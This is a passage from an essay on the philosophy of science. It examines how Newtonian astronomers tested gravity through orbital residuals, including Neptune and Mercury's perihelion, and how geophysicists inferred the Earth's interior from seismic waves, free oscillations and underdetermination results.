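Newton also needed the third law to determine which bodies in the solar system really move. If every pull within the system is matched by an equal and opposite pull, these pulls cannot change the motion of the system's centre of mass, so that centre can serve as the fixed point. The centre of mass of the Sun and Jupiter lies about 742,000 kilometres from the Sun's centre, just outside its surface. For the Sun and the Earth, the distance is only about 450 kilometres. The Sun therefore moves a little, while the Earth travels around it once a year. This was the argument against Tycho's system that Kepler had lacked. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant recognised that it requires the third law.

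Miyake looks for the justification in the long research programme that followed, in which astronomers successfully used the third law to separate the forces in the solar system. He makes the same kind of argument for Kepler's assumptions, but it is stronger here because the later successes were far more numerous and precise.

But the argument supports the law's claim that attraction is mutual much better than its claim that the two forces are equal. Astronomers gathered excellent evidence of mutual attraction because they could calculate and observe how the planets disturb one another. In orbital calculations, however, as Smith points out, the masses of the attracting bodies merely stand in for the strengths of their pulls, from which astronomers had inferred them. An astronomer could replace every mass with the corresponding μ and predict practically the same positions. Stan and Smeenk,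 in *Theory, Evidence, Data*, likewise contrast the ample evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance with the weak evidence that it depends on both masses. Decisive evidence came only from laboratory experiments, beginning in the later nineteenth century, in which physicists varied the attracting masses.

### Testing a theory by its residuals

Astronomers can test a theory such as Newton's by calculating where a planet should be and checking whether it is there. In 1980 the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that the usual account of such tests leaves out an assumption the calculation requires, that no forces are acting except those included in it. He called such assumptions *provisos*. The law of gravity does not include this one, since it specifies how bodies attract but not how many bodies there are, or whether magnetism or friction also affects them. If the planet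 turns up in the wrong place, the law may be wrong, or the list of forces may be incomplete.

Smith argues that astronomers were mostly testing their list of known forces. They assumed the theory of gravity, calculated the orbits from those forces, and compared the results with observation. If the remaining difference, or residual, had a clear pattern, they looked for its physical source. The source had to be robust, meaning that it had other effects someone could check. Astronomers then added it to the calculation, which usually exposed a smaller residual, and began again. Smith calls this "closing the loop". In his view, a residual counts against the theory only if nobody can find a robust source for it that is compatible with the theory.

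The residual that led to Neptune's discovery was unusual in coming from an unknown object. By the early eighteenth century astronomers knew that Jupiter and Saturn were drifting from their predicted positions. Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every 20 years. If the two orbits were circles with the same centre, each planet's effects on the other before and after the meeting would cancel. The orbits are slightly off-centre, so a small effect remains. Each meeting takes place a little more than two thirds of the way around from the last one, so two out of every three fall on the same side of the orbits. The small effects therefore add up for about 450 years before they reverse.

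The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked this out in 1785. The full cycle lasts nearly 900 years, but the observations then available covered only about 200. It moves Saturn by up to 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon. Astronomers already knew the shapes of both orbits, but no one before Laplace had noticed this effect of those shapes.

Records of ancient eclipses suggested that the Moon was gradually speeding up, enough to put it about 10 arcseconds ahead over a century. In 1787 Laplace attributed this to a slow change in the shape of the Earth's orbit, and his figure matched the observations. In the 1850s the English astronomer John Couch Adams carried the calculation further and found that this change produces only about half the effect. Much of the rest comes from the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation and affect the Moon's orbit, although confirming this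 took another six decades. Laplace's calculation had agreed with observation for more than sixty years only because the error from leaving out some terms compensated for the missing effect of the tides.

This supports Smith's view that an explained residual can be better evidence than simple agreement. His best example is another irregularity in the Moon's motion. In 1919 the astronomer Ernest Brown published a theory of that motion with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity. To match the observations, he had to add one more term that had no physical explanation. Without it, the Moon's observed position differed from the predicted one by up to 15 arcseconds, in a cycle of roughly 225 years.

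Brown saw two possible causes, an unknown force on the Moon or uneven rotation of the Earth. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, and if a clock runs slow, everything timed by it seems to move too fast. Observations of the Moon alone could not separate the two causes. But a faulty clock would affect all bodies in proportion to their speed, so Mercury, which moves through about a third as many degrees a day as the Moon, should show the same pattern at about a third of the size. A force on the Moon would not produce this pattern in Mercury.

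In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones scaled up the small residuals of Mercury and the Sun, plotted them with the Moon's, and found that all three followed the same curve. This suggested that the Earth's rotation fluctuates, which atomic clocks later confirmed. Large errors in the 1,400 terms of Brown's theory of the Moon, or in the many terms for Mercury, would have hidden the shared curve, so the result was also evidence for those terms. If Brown's theory had matched the observations from the start, no one could have been sure how much of the agreement came from adjusting its constants to fit.

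### Is the method circular?

Smith admits that it is partly circular to assume Newton's theory to find a hidden force and then count that force as evidence for the theory, but denies that this makes the test empty.

He points out that before Einstein the observations did not depend on the theory of gravity. Astronomers corrected the positions of planets for the bending of light in the atmosphere and for the movement of the Earth, and neither correction used Newton's law. The theory therefore could not guarantee that the residuals would have a recognisable pattern, or that they would shrink. Astronomers also cannot invent a new force whenever they need one, because the force must have other effects. Newton's calculation accounted for only half of the rotation of the Moon's orbit, and he thought that the Earth's magnetism might also affect the orbit. He did not use the missing half to calculate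 the strength of the magnetism, because that would have made the theory fit the observations whatever the truth was. The French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut showed in 1749 that the missing half came from terms that Newton had left out.

Each success also limited what astronomers could propose next. For instance, they could see the residual in the orbit of Uranus only after subtracting the larger effects of Jupiter and Saturn. Changing Saturn's mass later to explain something else would have upset the results for Uranus. If the theory were false, astronomers should eventually have found a residual that they could not explain within these limits.

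This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it leaves the test without a deadline.

 

An astronomer who can't explain a residual can always say that its source hasn't been found yet, and sometimes this is the right response. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb reported a residual in the orbit of Venus that was three times its probable error. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys held it against Einstein's theory, which did not explain it. The residual disappeared when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s. Small residuals in the orbit of Uranus led people to search for a tenth planet until 1993, when Myles Standish showed that they vanish with the correct mass for Neptune. It would have been a mistake to reject Newton's theory because of either planet's residuals.

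### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and over the following decades it departed from its calculated orbit. By the mid-1840s the discrepancy had reached 120 arcseconds. Some astronomers wondered whether the inverse-square law failed beyond Saturn. Adams and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier independently assumed that the law was correct and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In September 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

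The predicted direction was much more accurate than the predicted mass and orbit. Both men's estimates of Neptune's mass were far too high, and they placed it too far away, on a much more elongated orbit than its real, nearly circular one. The errors in mass and distance partly offset each other, because a planet's pull on Uranus depends on its mass divided by the square of its distance from Uranus. A planet four times as heavy and twice as far away pulls just as hard. The residual could not determine both mass and distance, much as the lamp readings fixed only the product of *s* and *b*.

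Neptune's direction was easier to find because Uranus, which moves faster, overtook it in 1821. Before then Neptune was ahead and pulled Uranus forward, and afterwards it was behind and pulled Uranus back. The date of the change showed roughly where the unknown planet had been, whatever its mass. If the observations had not covered the years on both sides of 1821, the same calculation would probably have failed.

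After inferring Neptune from its pull on Uranus, astronomers confirmed it through its other effects. They saw it as a disc through the telescope, used its moon Triton to measure its mass separately, and found that it also disturbs Saturn.

In 1859 Le Verrier announced that Mercury's *perihelion*, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, was advancing about 38 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicted. Newcomb revised this excess to 43 in 1882. Seen from the Earth, the perihelion moves by about 5,601 arcseconds a century. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,026 of these, and the pulls of the other planets for 532. The remaining 43 are less than 1 percent of the total, so they are significant only if astronomers calculated both larger effects very accurately.

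The obvious explanation was a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which astronomers named Vulcan. This was a reasonable guess, since the same reasoning had just led to Neptune, but no one ever confirmed a sighting. In 1895 Newcomb considered the more plausible causes of the advance and rejected them all, many because they would have disturbed Venus, the Earth or Mars in ways that astronomers did not see. A large enough bulge at the Sun's equator would have explained the advance, but measurements of the Sun's outline ruled it out.

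Newcomb still had to publish accurate tables, so he followed a suggestion by the astronomer Asaph Hall and changed the exponent in the law of gravity from −2 to −2.0000001612. Newton's formula for the angle between an orbit's farthest points then gives an extra turn of 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, which adds up to the required 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. The same change would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 140 arcseconds a century. In 1903 Brown showed that the Moon's motion allowed only about a quarter of that change, so the new exponent could not be right.

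In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds. The table compares his theory with Newcomb's correction for all four inner planets, in arcseconds per century.

| Planet | Residual in 1895 | Newcomb's correction | Later residual | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
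| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 17.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.35 |

Newcomb chose his correction to fit Mercury. In 1895 it also agreed with the other planets within the uncertainty, but only because astronomers knew their orbits poorly. Better observations later showed that the correction was about twice as large as it should have been for Venus and about four times as large for Mars.

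Astronomers could not tell from the residuals alone that Uranus required a new planet and Mercury a new theory. Smith quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who remarks that no single disagreement between theory and experiment comes marked as important. Einstein explained Mercury's residual 56 years after Le Verrier announced it. The failure to find a source for the residual did not by itself overturn Newton's theory, because astronomers could not be sure that the failure was final until they had a theory that explained the residual.

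### What survived the change to Einstein's theory

General relativity contradicts some of Newton's basic assumptions, including his assumption that all observers agree on whether two distant events are simultaneous. Smith shows that the forces and masses astronomers had inferred from Newton's theory still hold. Neptune still explains the residual in Uranus's motion, and the off-centre orbits of Jupiter and Saturn still explain their 900-year cycle.

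They survived because Einstein required his theory to give almost the same results as Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady. Even for Mercury, the correction to Newton's equation is about ten million times smaller than the main term. Einstein's explanation of the 43 arcseconds also relied on Newtonian calculations, because the 43 are left after subtracting the 532 caused by the other planets. If that subtraction had been wrong, the agreement with his theory would have been a coincidence. Smith concludes that Mercury's residual was evidence against Newton's theory as an exact law, but for it as an approximation within the solar system.

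According to Smith, the most secure knowledge from this research is about which details of the solar system affect the orbits, and by how much. For example, Saturn would follow a measurably different path without Jupiter, whether or not the component forces on it are real. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denied that component forces exist, while Rowbottom, in *On Component Forces in Physics*, defends them on historical and operational grounds.

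Every observation that supported Newton before 1859 fitted general relativity equally well, so Smith does not claim that the evidence could have excluded a theory like Einstein's. The planets were also a misleading sample, because the Sun's gravity is weak and steady compared with what general relativity allows elsewhere. Astronomers before Einstein could not have known this, because they had no theory that described what strong gravity would do.

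## The Earth's interior from seismic waves

The Moon's orbit and Cavendish's experiment together give the Earth's mass but not its distribution inside the planet, which geophysicists learned mostly from earthquakes. In 1889 the German physicist Ernst von Rebeur-Paschwitz was measuring the Moon's pull in Potsdam and Wilhelmshaven when his sensitive instruments recorded an unexplained disturbance. He read about an earthquake in Tokyo on the same day and inferred that its waves had reached Germany. By 1940 seismologists had identified the crust, the rocky mantle beneath it, and an outer and an inner core, and two groups had built detailed models of the interior that closely agreed. Miyake, in *Progress in Seismology*, attributes this progress to better methods for interpreting complicated recordings.

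### Source and path

An earthquake begins when rock slips suddenly along a fault, typically 10 to 100 kilometres down, too deep to observe directly. The slip sends waves through the Earth, and instruments at the surface record the shaking as a line called a seismogram. The shape of the line depends on both what happened at the fault (the source) and the rock the waves crossed (the path), so every seismogram combines the effects of the two.

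To locate an earthquake from its waves, a seismologist needs to know how fast they travel, but measuring their speed requires knowing how far they travelled. In rock near the surface, the fastest waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second and a slower kind at about 3.5. Both leave the fault together, so the gap between their arrivals grows by one second for every 8.4 kilometres they travel. A gap of 24 seconds therefore puts the earthquake about 200 kilometres away. If both speeds are really 5 percent lower, the earthquake is 5 percent closer, and the seismologist cannot detect the error from the gap alone.

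In *The Structure and Growth of Evidence about the Earth's Deep Interior*, Miyake calls locating earthquakes and determining wave speeds intertwined problems, because a better solution to either one helps to solve the other. Seismologists improved their estimates of the two in turn, much as Kepler had done with the orbits of the Earth and Mars. Recordings from many stations help, because a wrong location makes the waves seem early on one side of the earthquake and late on the other. Explosions help even more, because the people who set them off know exactly where and when they happened. But as Mosegaard and Tarantola (2000) point out in *Probabilistic Approach to Inverse Problems*, for most earthquakes seismologists still infer both the source and the structure of the Earth from the same seismograms.

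### Identifying the waves

The theory was ready before the recordings. In 1847 the British mathematician William Hopkins gave the speeds of the two kinds of wave that can pass through an elastic solid. *Pressure waves* squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, and *shear waves* shake it from side to side. Their speeds, α and β, are

α = √((K + 4μ/3)/ρ)

β = √(μ/ρ),

where ρ is the density, *K* is the incompressibility (how strongly the material resists squeezing) and μ is the rigidity (how strongly it resists a change of shape). Pressure waves are always faster. A liquid has no rigidity, so β is zero and shear waves cannot cross it. Hopkins relied heavily on earlier work on light, which physicists then believed to be a vibration of a solid ether. The ether does not exist, but the equations work for rock.

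To use pressure and shear waves, seismologists had to identify them on a seismogram. A typical recording of a distant earthquake starts with small tremors, followed by much larger waves. The tremors might have been pressure waves, and the large waves might have been either shear waves or the slower surface waves that Lord Rayleigh had predicted in 1885.

The British seismologist John Milne had organised a network of 22 stations around the world by 1898, and he plotted how long the waves in each part of the recording took to reach different distances. The points for the large waves fell close to a straight line, as they should for waves moving along the surface at a steady speed. The Scottish physicist Cargill Knott objected that shear waves through the interior could produce the same line if their speed changed with depth, and the data were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

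Richard Oldham, who directed the Geological Survey of India, made the breakthrough in 1900. In Italian recordings of the great Assam earthquake of 1897, he noticed that the small tremors had two distinct parts. He found the same two parts in recordings of other earthquakes and identified them as the pressure and shear waves. That left surface waves as the explanation for the large waves, which Knott grudgingly accepted as likely in 1902. Miyake notes that the evidence was thin. It came from a few earthquakes and mainly European stations, and seismologists usually had to infer when each earthquake had started.

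### How seismologists found the core

In 1906 Oldham assumed his identification of the waves was correct and looked for where the recordings did not fit. Using fourteen earthquakes, he found that the travel time of the shear waves jumped between 120 and 130 degrees from the earthquake. (Seismologists measure distance as an angle at the Earth's centre, so the point opposite the earthquake is 180 degrees away.) He proposed that the Earth has a central core in which shear waves travel much more slowly.

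For simplicity, Oldham assumed that the waves travel in straight lines. A straight line to a point 120 degrees away comes within 0.5 Earth radii of the centre, and a line to 130 degrees comes within 0.42. If a core delays the waves that go farther than this, its edge must be at roughly that depth. Oldham put the core's radius at 0.4 of the Earth's.

Emil Wiechert, a physicist at Göttingen, rejected this argument the following year. The shear wave that travels directly to a station is called S. Another, called SS, bounces off the surface about halfway and arrives later. Wiechert argued that Oldham had lost track of S at around 120 degrees and measured SS instead, and that this switch caused the jump in travel time. Historians now think Wiechert was right. Oldham was therefore correct that the Earth has a core, but he had misread the evidence that led him to that conclusion.

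To avoid such mistakes, seismologists needed to predict when each wave should arrive. The waves curve, because their speed changes with depth, so this meant finding the speeds first. The Göttingen mathematician Gustav Herglotz solved the problem in 1907, and Wiechert simplified his method. If *T* is the travel time and Δ the distance as an angle, then the slope of the travel-time curve is

dT/dΔ = r/v,

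where *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre to the deepest point on the wave's path, and *v* is the speed there. The slope gives only the ratio of the two. Herglotz showed how to find *r* by combining the slopes at all shorter distances, and *v* follows.

The method needs waves that curve back up from every depth. Where the speed drops sharply, waves bend downward instead, and none has its deepest point just below the drop. This happens at the core's boundary, where pressure waves slow from about 13.7 to 8.1 kilometres per second as they enter the core. Seismologists therefore cannot simply continue the calculation from the mantle into the core.

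Wiechert's student Beno Gutenberg took a different approach to the core in a 1914 paper. He calculated when waves that bounced off a core, or passed through it, should reach the surface. He then looked for those waves in the recordings and used their arrival times to work out the core's size. One of them, which he called ScPcS, travels down as a shear wave, crosses the core as a pressure wave and comes up as a shear wave again. Gutenberg assumed a core to find the evidence for it, but the recordings could have proved him wrong, because without a core they would not have shown a whole family of waves at the predicted times.

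Almost no one noticed this work. The First World War broke out that year, and Gutenberg lost his post and spent much of the next decade managing a soap factory while doing geophysics at night. British and German seismologists stopped communicating. In Britain, G. W. Walker's textbook *Modern Seismology* (1913) had already dismissed the core as an unnecessary hypothesis, on the grounds that other waves easily hide S waves at large distances.

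British seismologists then ran into a version of Oldham's problem. The astronomer H. H. Turner was comparing the arrival times of new earthquakes with a standard table, and in a report for 1915 he described shear waves that departed from it systematically. He called this the "Y-phenomenon". Colleagues suggested various reflected waves as the cause, but no one identified it until 1926, when the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wrote to Turner about Gutenberg's paper and Turner saw at once that the wave was ScPcS. At great distances it arrives slightly before S, because pressure waves in the core are faster than shear waves in the lower mantle. Observers had been labelling the first wave to arrive at about the right time as S. Jeffreys later wrote that beyond 83 degrees there had been "hardly any genuine readings of S".

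More recordings would not have solved the problem, because most stations were making the same mistake. The British had plenty of data but lacked the calculations needed to interpret them. Miyake concludes that seismologists made progress by explaining each reliable anomaly in a way that other observations could confirm. Oldham's core did not meet this standard in 1906, but Gutenberg's did, because it explained many different waves. The core's radius is now estimated at about 3,480 kilometres, or 0.55 of the Earth's. The exact figure took longer to settle, and Dziewonski and Haddon (1974) reviewed estimates between 3,486 and 3,490 kilometres, larger than the value Jeffreys had used.

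### From wave speeds to density

Wave speeds alone do not determine a rock's density, incompressibility or rigidity. At the bottom of the mantle, pressure waves travel at 13.7 kilometres per second and shear waves at 7.26. Rock 5.57 times as dense as water would carry them at these speeds if its incompressibility (K) were 656 gigapascals and its rigidity (μ) were 294, but so would rock with twice the density, incompressibility and rigidity. The two speeds give two equations in three unknowns, so they determine only the ratios K/ρ and μ/ρ, where ρ is the density.

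In 1923 the American geophysicists Erskine Williamson and Leason Adams used the first of these ratios to find how density changes with depth. Going down a short distance *dz* raises the pressure by ρg dz, where *g* is the strength of gravity at that depth. A rise in pressure *dP* makes rock denser by the fraction dP/K. Combining the two gives the Adams–Williamson equation:

dρ/dz = ρg/(K/ρ), where K/ρ = α² − 4β²/3.

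A geophysicist can start from a known density at the top of a layer and calculate the density in small steps downward. At each step, *g* depends on how much mass lies below. At the bottom of the mantle, where *g* is about 10.7 metres per second per second, the density increases by about 0.9 percent for every 100 kilometres of depth.

The equation assumes that the whole layer consists of the same material, that only the weight of the rock above compresses it, and that the temperature rises with depth only as much as the compression would heat the rock. Adams and Williamson applied it from surface rock to the centre. The resulting Earth had too little mass, so they concluded that the centre must contain something denser than compressed rock, probably iron.

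The Earth's total mass and its *moment of inertia* provide further checks. The moment of inertia measures how far the mass lies from the axis of rotation, and geophysicists calculate it from the planet's shape and the slow wobble of its axis. A sphere of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R* has a moment of inertia of 0.4MR². The Earth's is about 0.33MR², so its mass must be concentrated towards the centre.

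A simple model treats the Earth as a uniform mantle around a uniform core with a radius 0.546 of the Earth's. The total mass requires an average density 5.51 times that of water. The mass and the moment of inertia together give a density of about 4.2 for the mantle and 12.5 for the core. With Oldham's core radius of 0.4, the same calculation gives 4.4 and 22, which would make the core denser than gold, so the larger core is clearly more plausible. Its calculated density is still well above the modern average of about 11, because the model ignores the fact that rock and iron become denser with depth. As with the lamps, the exact match to both measurements is not evidence that the model is right.

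Jeffreys's student Keith Bullen combined all of this evidence in 1936. He applied the Adams–Williamson equation to the whole mantle, assuming it was the same material throughout, and subtracted the mantle's mass and moment of inertia from the Earth's. The moment of inertia left over was too large for the core's mass. The liquid core would have had to be densest on the outside, which is not stable. Because the Earth's moment of inertia had been measured separately, Bullen could use it to test his assumption. He concluded that the mantle could not be uniform, and the size of the mismatch helped him correct the assumption. Experimenters later showed that the minerals in mantle rock collapse into denser forms at high pressure.

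### Why many different Earths fit the data

Density can differ at every depth. Miyake points out in *Underdetermination and indirect measurement* that geophysicists would therefore have to determine infinitely many values from a finite number of observations to know it everywhere.

The Earth's mass and moment of inertia do not determine the density at each depth. Consider a model with three layers: the core, a lower layer that extends to 0.8 of the Earth's radius, and an upper layer above that. Raising the density of the core by 1 (in multiples of the density of water), lowering that of the lower layer by 0.87 and raising that of the upper layer by 0.29 changes neither the total mass nor the moment of inertia. A third measurement might rule out this change, but with four layers another change would fit all three measurements, and a real planet can be divided into any number of layers.

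In 1967 the American geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert proved a general version of this for what they called gross Earth data. Backus and Gilbert (1970) define these as single numbers that describe the whole Earth, such as its mass or the frequency of one of its vibrations. For any finite set of independent data of this kind, either no model of the Earth fits or infinitely many do.

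A very large earthquake makes the whole planet vibrate at particular frequencies, which depend on the density and stiffness at every depth. Seismologists were able to record this new evidence in the 1960s because two of the largest earthquakes on record happened to occur when digital computers could help with the analysis. Gilbert and Backus (1968), in *Approximate Solutions to the Inverse Normal Mode Problem*, presented two models with different shear-wave speeds in the upper mantle. Both matched the observed periods, which ranged from 1.4 to 54 minutes, with a typical error of about 0.3 percent and at most 1.3 percent.

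Frank Press, also in 1968, tried to find out how much models that fit the data could differ. His computer generated models at random, keeping the wave speeds and densities at each depth within limits he had set in advance. It tested each model against the travel times of earthquake waves, the periods of 97 vibrations, and the Earth's mass and moment of inertia. To save time, it discarded many models after testing only part of them. According to Sambridge and Mosegaard (2002), in *Monte Carlo Methods in Geophysical Inverse Problems*, only 6 of the 5 million models tested passed.

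The method was attractive because it did not require a simple relation between the Earth's structure and the data. Researchers also hoped that comparing the six successful models would show which features the data determined. If all six had nearly the same density at some depth, that density was probably about right.

But six models are a very small sample of an infinite set. As Sambridge and Mosegaard explain, no one could know whether the computer had tested enough of them. The models that fit the data might form separate groups, and a random search could miss an entire group, including the one that contains the real Earth. Press himself described his range of successful models as "a guide to hypotheses rather than firm conclusions". In 1969, Bullen and his colleague R. A. W. Haddon also objected that a random search hardly ever produces a smooth, simple profile, so the successful models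 were likely to contain wiggles that the data did not require.

Researchers can remove the wiggles by allowing only models in which density changes slowly with depth. All the models that fit the data will then agree closely, but much of that agreement comes from the smoothness rule, so the density seems more precisely known than it is.

### What the data do determine

Backus and Gilbert proposed estimating the average density over a range of depths instead of the density at a single depth. This average may be nearly the same in every model that fits the data, even if the density at a single depth could be almost anything.

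Suppose that *x* and *y* are the densities of two neighbouring layers, and that two measurements give *x* + *y* and *x* + 0.9*y*, each with a typical error of 0.1. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 10 gives *y*, but the multiplication also enlarges the errors, so *y* is typically off by 1.4. The average of *x* and *y* is half of the first measurement, with a typical error of only 0.05, so the data determine the average about 28 times as precisely as *y*.

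The Backus–Gilbert method does this with hundreds of measurements. The calculation starts from a model of the Earth. For each vibration, it uses the fractional residual in the frequency, written dₖ for the kth vibration, and multiplies it by a number aₖ. The sum is

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … = ∫ R(r) (δρ/ρ) dr,

where δρ/ρ is the fractional error in the model's density at radius *r*, and R(r) is the weight that the combination gives to that radius. The geophysicist chooses the multipliers so that the weights add up to 1, are large near the depth of interest and are close to zero elsewhere. They must also nearly cancel the effects of errors in the wave speeds. As with the two layers, concentrating the weight in a narrower range usually makes the error larger.

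Masters and Gubbins (2003), in *On the resolution of density within the Earth*, applied the method to about 850 vibrations, more than 50 of which are sensitive to the inner core. At 2,000 kilometres from the centre, the data fix the density to within 0.5 percent if it is averaged over about 270 kilometres. For the same error, the shortest averaging range is about 150 kilometres in the mantle and 400 kilometres at the top of the inner core. Requiring an error much smaller than 0.5 percent usually made the averaging range wider than the Earth's radius, which would make the result useless.

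Average densities can still be enough to estimate a specific quantity, such as the jump in density at the inner core's surface. As the inner core grows, liquid iron freezes onto it and leaves behind lighter material, which rises and helps to drive the Earth's magnetic field. The energy available from this process depends on the density jump. Masters and Gubbins compared the average density of the 500 kilometres above the surface with that of the 500 kilometres below, and found that the lower layer was denser by 1.09 ± 0.18 times the density of water. Compression over that distance accounts for 0.27 of the difference, in good agreement with the Adams–Williamson equation. That leaves a jump of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.57 in earlier models.

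However, the method assumes that the relation is linear, so doubling a change in density would double its effect on every frequency. Miyake notes in *Reference Models* that geophysicists already knew this assumption was false when Backus and Gilbert first used it. The assumption is nearly true if the starting model is close to the real Earth, but no one can directly check whether the model is that close.

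Masters and Gubbins discarded the vibrations that departed most from linearity, and treated the most precise measurements as less precise than they were, so that small departures would not matter. To test their method, they invented data for an Earth whose inner core was 10 percent denser than in their model, and the method recovered the correct density. They also started from five different models, which fitted the real data to very different extents, and got the same averages within the uncertainty. This is strong evidence that the results do not depend on the choice of standard starting model. But all five models have broadly the same structure, so the test does not cover an Earth radically different from all of them.

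### PREM and the danger of a wrong starting point

By the early 1970s, geophysicists were adding new data to older models in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. A committee began work on a standard model in 1971. Ten years later Adam Dziewonski and Don Anderson published the *Preliminary Reference Earth Model*, or PREM, which geophysicists still use. It gives the Earth's density and elastic properties at each distance from the centre, but leaves out differences between places at the same depth.

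PREM describes much of the interior with simple mathematical curves. No one thinks the Earth's density really follows these curves, but they make travel times vary smoothly with distance, which makes it easier to calculate residuals, the observed travel times minus the predicted ones. Seismologists use the residuals to map differences between places, a method called *seismic tomography*. A wave that arrives early, for instance, may have crossed an unusually cold, stiff region. Tomography resembles the astronomers' use of residuals to find unknown planets, except that seismologists know from the start that their reference model is false.

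According to Miyake, the reference model has to be "false in the right way". If it is wrong in some more damaging respect, the residuals may not correspond to anything real, and researchers could spend years explaining features that exist only because they subtracted the wrong predictions. For example, PREM has a sharp boundary 220 kilometres down, while some later reference models have no jump in wave speed there. In a region without such a boundary, part of the residual comes from the boundary in PREM. Starting again from several reference models, as Masters and Gubbins did, is a good way to catch such errors, provided that the models do not all share them.

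Some errors do affect every model. Hopkins's equations treat rock as perfectly elastic, so that it springs back without losing any energy. Real rock absorbs a little energy from each wave, which makes rapid vibrations travel slightly faster than slow ones. At absorption levels typical of the lower mantle, a shear wave vibrating once a second travels about 0.7 percent faster than one vibrating once every 1,000 seconds, a difference of nearly 10 seconds over a 22-minute journey. A seismologist who ignored absorption would get higher speeds from short earthquake waves than from the slow ringing of the whole Earth, even with perfect measurements. PREM includes the absorption at each depth, so one model can fit both kinds of data.

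Two kinds of data can expose a false assumption in this way only if the assumption affects them differently. Another common assumption is that waves travel through a given piece of rock at the same speed in every direction. Mosegaard and Tarantola note that an Earth whose rock varies from place to place could produce the same seismograms as a uniform Earth in which speed depends on direction. Choosing between these two descriptions involves structural uncertainty, which a precise fit to the seismograms does not resolve.

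Tomographic maps have the same limits as the earlier density profiles. The seismologist Franck Latallerie explains in *The uncertain tomographic lenses* that each value on a map is an average over a surrounding region. Where few waves have passed, that region may be huge, or may even lie away from the point on the map. If waves appear to travel 1 percent faster through a patch than through its surroundings, but the uncertainty is 2 percent, the difference may not be real. Freissler, Schuberth and Zaroli (2024) report that few studies have tried to calculate these averaging regions for every point on a map of the whole Earth, because doing so takes so much computation.

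Tsai, in *The Future of Earth Imaging*, argues that geophysicists have discovered enough plausible structures and should do more to test specific claims about them. Researchers would assume a particular kind of structure and use the data to estimate a few of its properties, such as its size. This advice seems sound when they have good reason to believe that the structure exists. But Tsai acknowledges that if they choose the wrong features to look for, they may misinterpret what is there. A flexible, blurry map avoids this risk, although the rules for smoothing it are also assumptions. Fichtner, Ritsema and Thrastarson (2025), in *A high-resolution discourse on seismic tomography*, argue that people judge which map is best partly by how well it satisfies their biases.

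Many geophysicists now report a range of models instead of a single best one. They assign each possible structure a probability from earlier geological knowledge, then adjust it based on how well the structure explains the data. Researchers wrote in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, in September 2026 that this shows which features the evidence supports and which remain uncertain. The method clearly improves on Press's search by making the initial assumptions explicit. Those assumptions may still be wrong, however, and a structure that no one included at the start cannot appear in the results.

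### Is the inner core turning?

Separating the effects of a seismic wave's source and path can still leave a combined effect, as studies of the inner core show. In 1996 two seismologists reported that the time waves take to cross the inner core had changed slightly over the years. They interpreted this as evidence that the inner core, which floats inside the liquid outer core, turns at a slightly different rate from the rest of the Earth. If the inner core's structure is uneven, its rotation relative to the rest of the Earth would bring different material into the waves' path.

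Seismologists can look for such changes by comparing earthquakes that repeat on the same patch of fault. If two of them are almost identical and the same station records both, the source has nearly the same effect on each seismogram, so any clear difference must come from something that changed along the path. If the difference appears only in waves that cross the inner core, the change is probably in or near the inner core.

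But this does not show that the inner core has turned. Its surface might have changed shape as iron froze onto it or melted away, which would also alter the waves, and both could happen at once. A single pair of earthquakes cannot separate these effects. If the inner core turned one way and later turned back, researchers could compare seismograms from two times when it was in the same position. If rotation were the only change, the seismograms would match, so any remaining difference would have to come from another change. This test needs a reliable way to tell when the inner core is back in position. If researchers judge this only by how well the seismograms match, they may mistake a change at the surface for a small rotation.

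### Does geophysics support scepticism about theories?

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about things no one can observe. Critics reply that other theories might fit all the same evidence. Realists usually ask for examples, and consider themselves entitled to ignore the possibility until someone produces one. Belot (2014), in *Down to Earth Underdetermination*, argues that geophysics shows why they are not entitled to ignore it.

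His clearest example is gravity. Even perfect measurements of gravity everywhere outside the Earth would fit infinitely many arrangements of mass inside it. A hollow sphere, for instance, pulls on objects outside it exactly as a solid sphere of the same mass does. Perfect data on the travel times of earthquake waves would determine some possible internal structures but not others. Neutrinos are particles that mostly pass straight through the Earth. If geophysicists knew what fraction of them the Earth absorbed along every possible line, they could work out its density everywhere.

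Belot then treats choosing a complete scientific theory as a much larger problem of the same kind, in which scientists reason backwards from all possible observations to the theory that would produce them. Many smaller inverse problems have no unique answer even with perfect data, so it would be rash to assume that this one does. He concludes that realists should carry the burden of proof.

A realist could reply that geophysics leaves open only particular facts, such as the density at some depth, and not the laws of physics. Belot is unconvinced because geophysicists reason in much the same way whether or not perfect data would settle their question, and he doubts that realists can trust this reasoning in one case and reject it in the other. This is a fair point, since real data are always finite.

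Miyake (2010) provided the starting point for a better reply in *Underdetermination in Geophysics*, before Belot's paper appeared. Underdetermination has different sources, and they do not all have the same consequences. Gravity data alone cannot rule out a hollow Earth, but waves that cross the centre do. However, more data of the same kind will never single out one of the infinitely many models that Backus and Gilbert proved must exist. But many of these models differ only in fine detail. If every reasonable model that fits has nearly the same average density for the outer core, geophysicists can know that average without knowing which model is right. Masters and Gubbins put it at 11.16 times the density of water, give or take 0.06.

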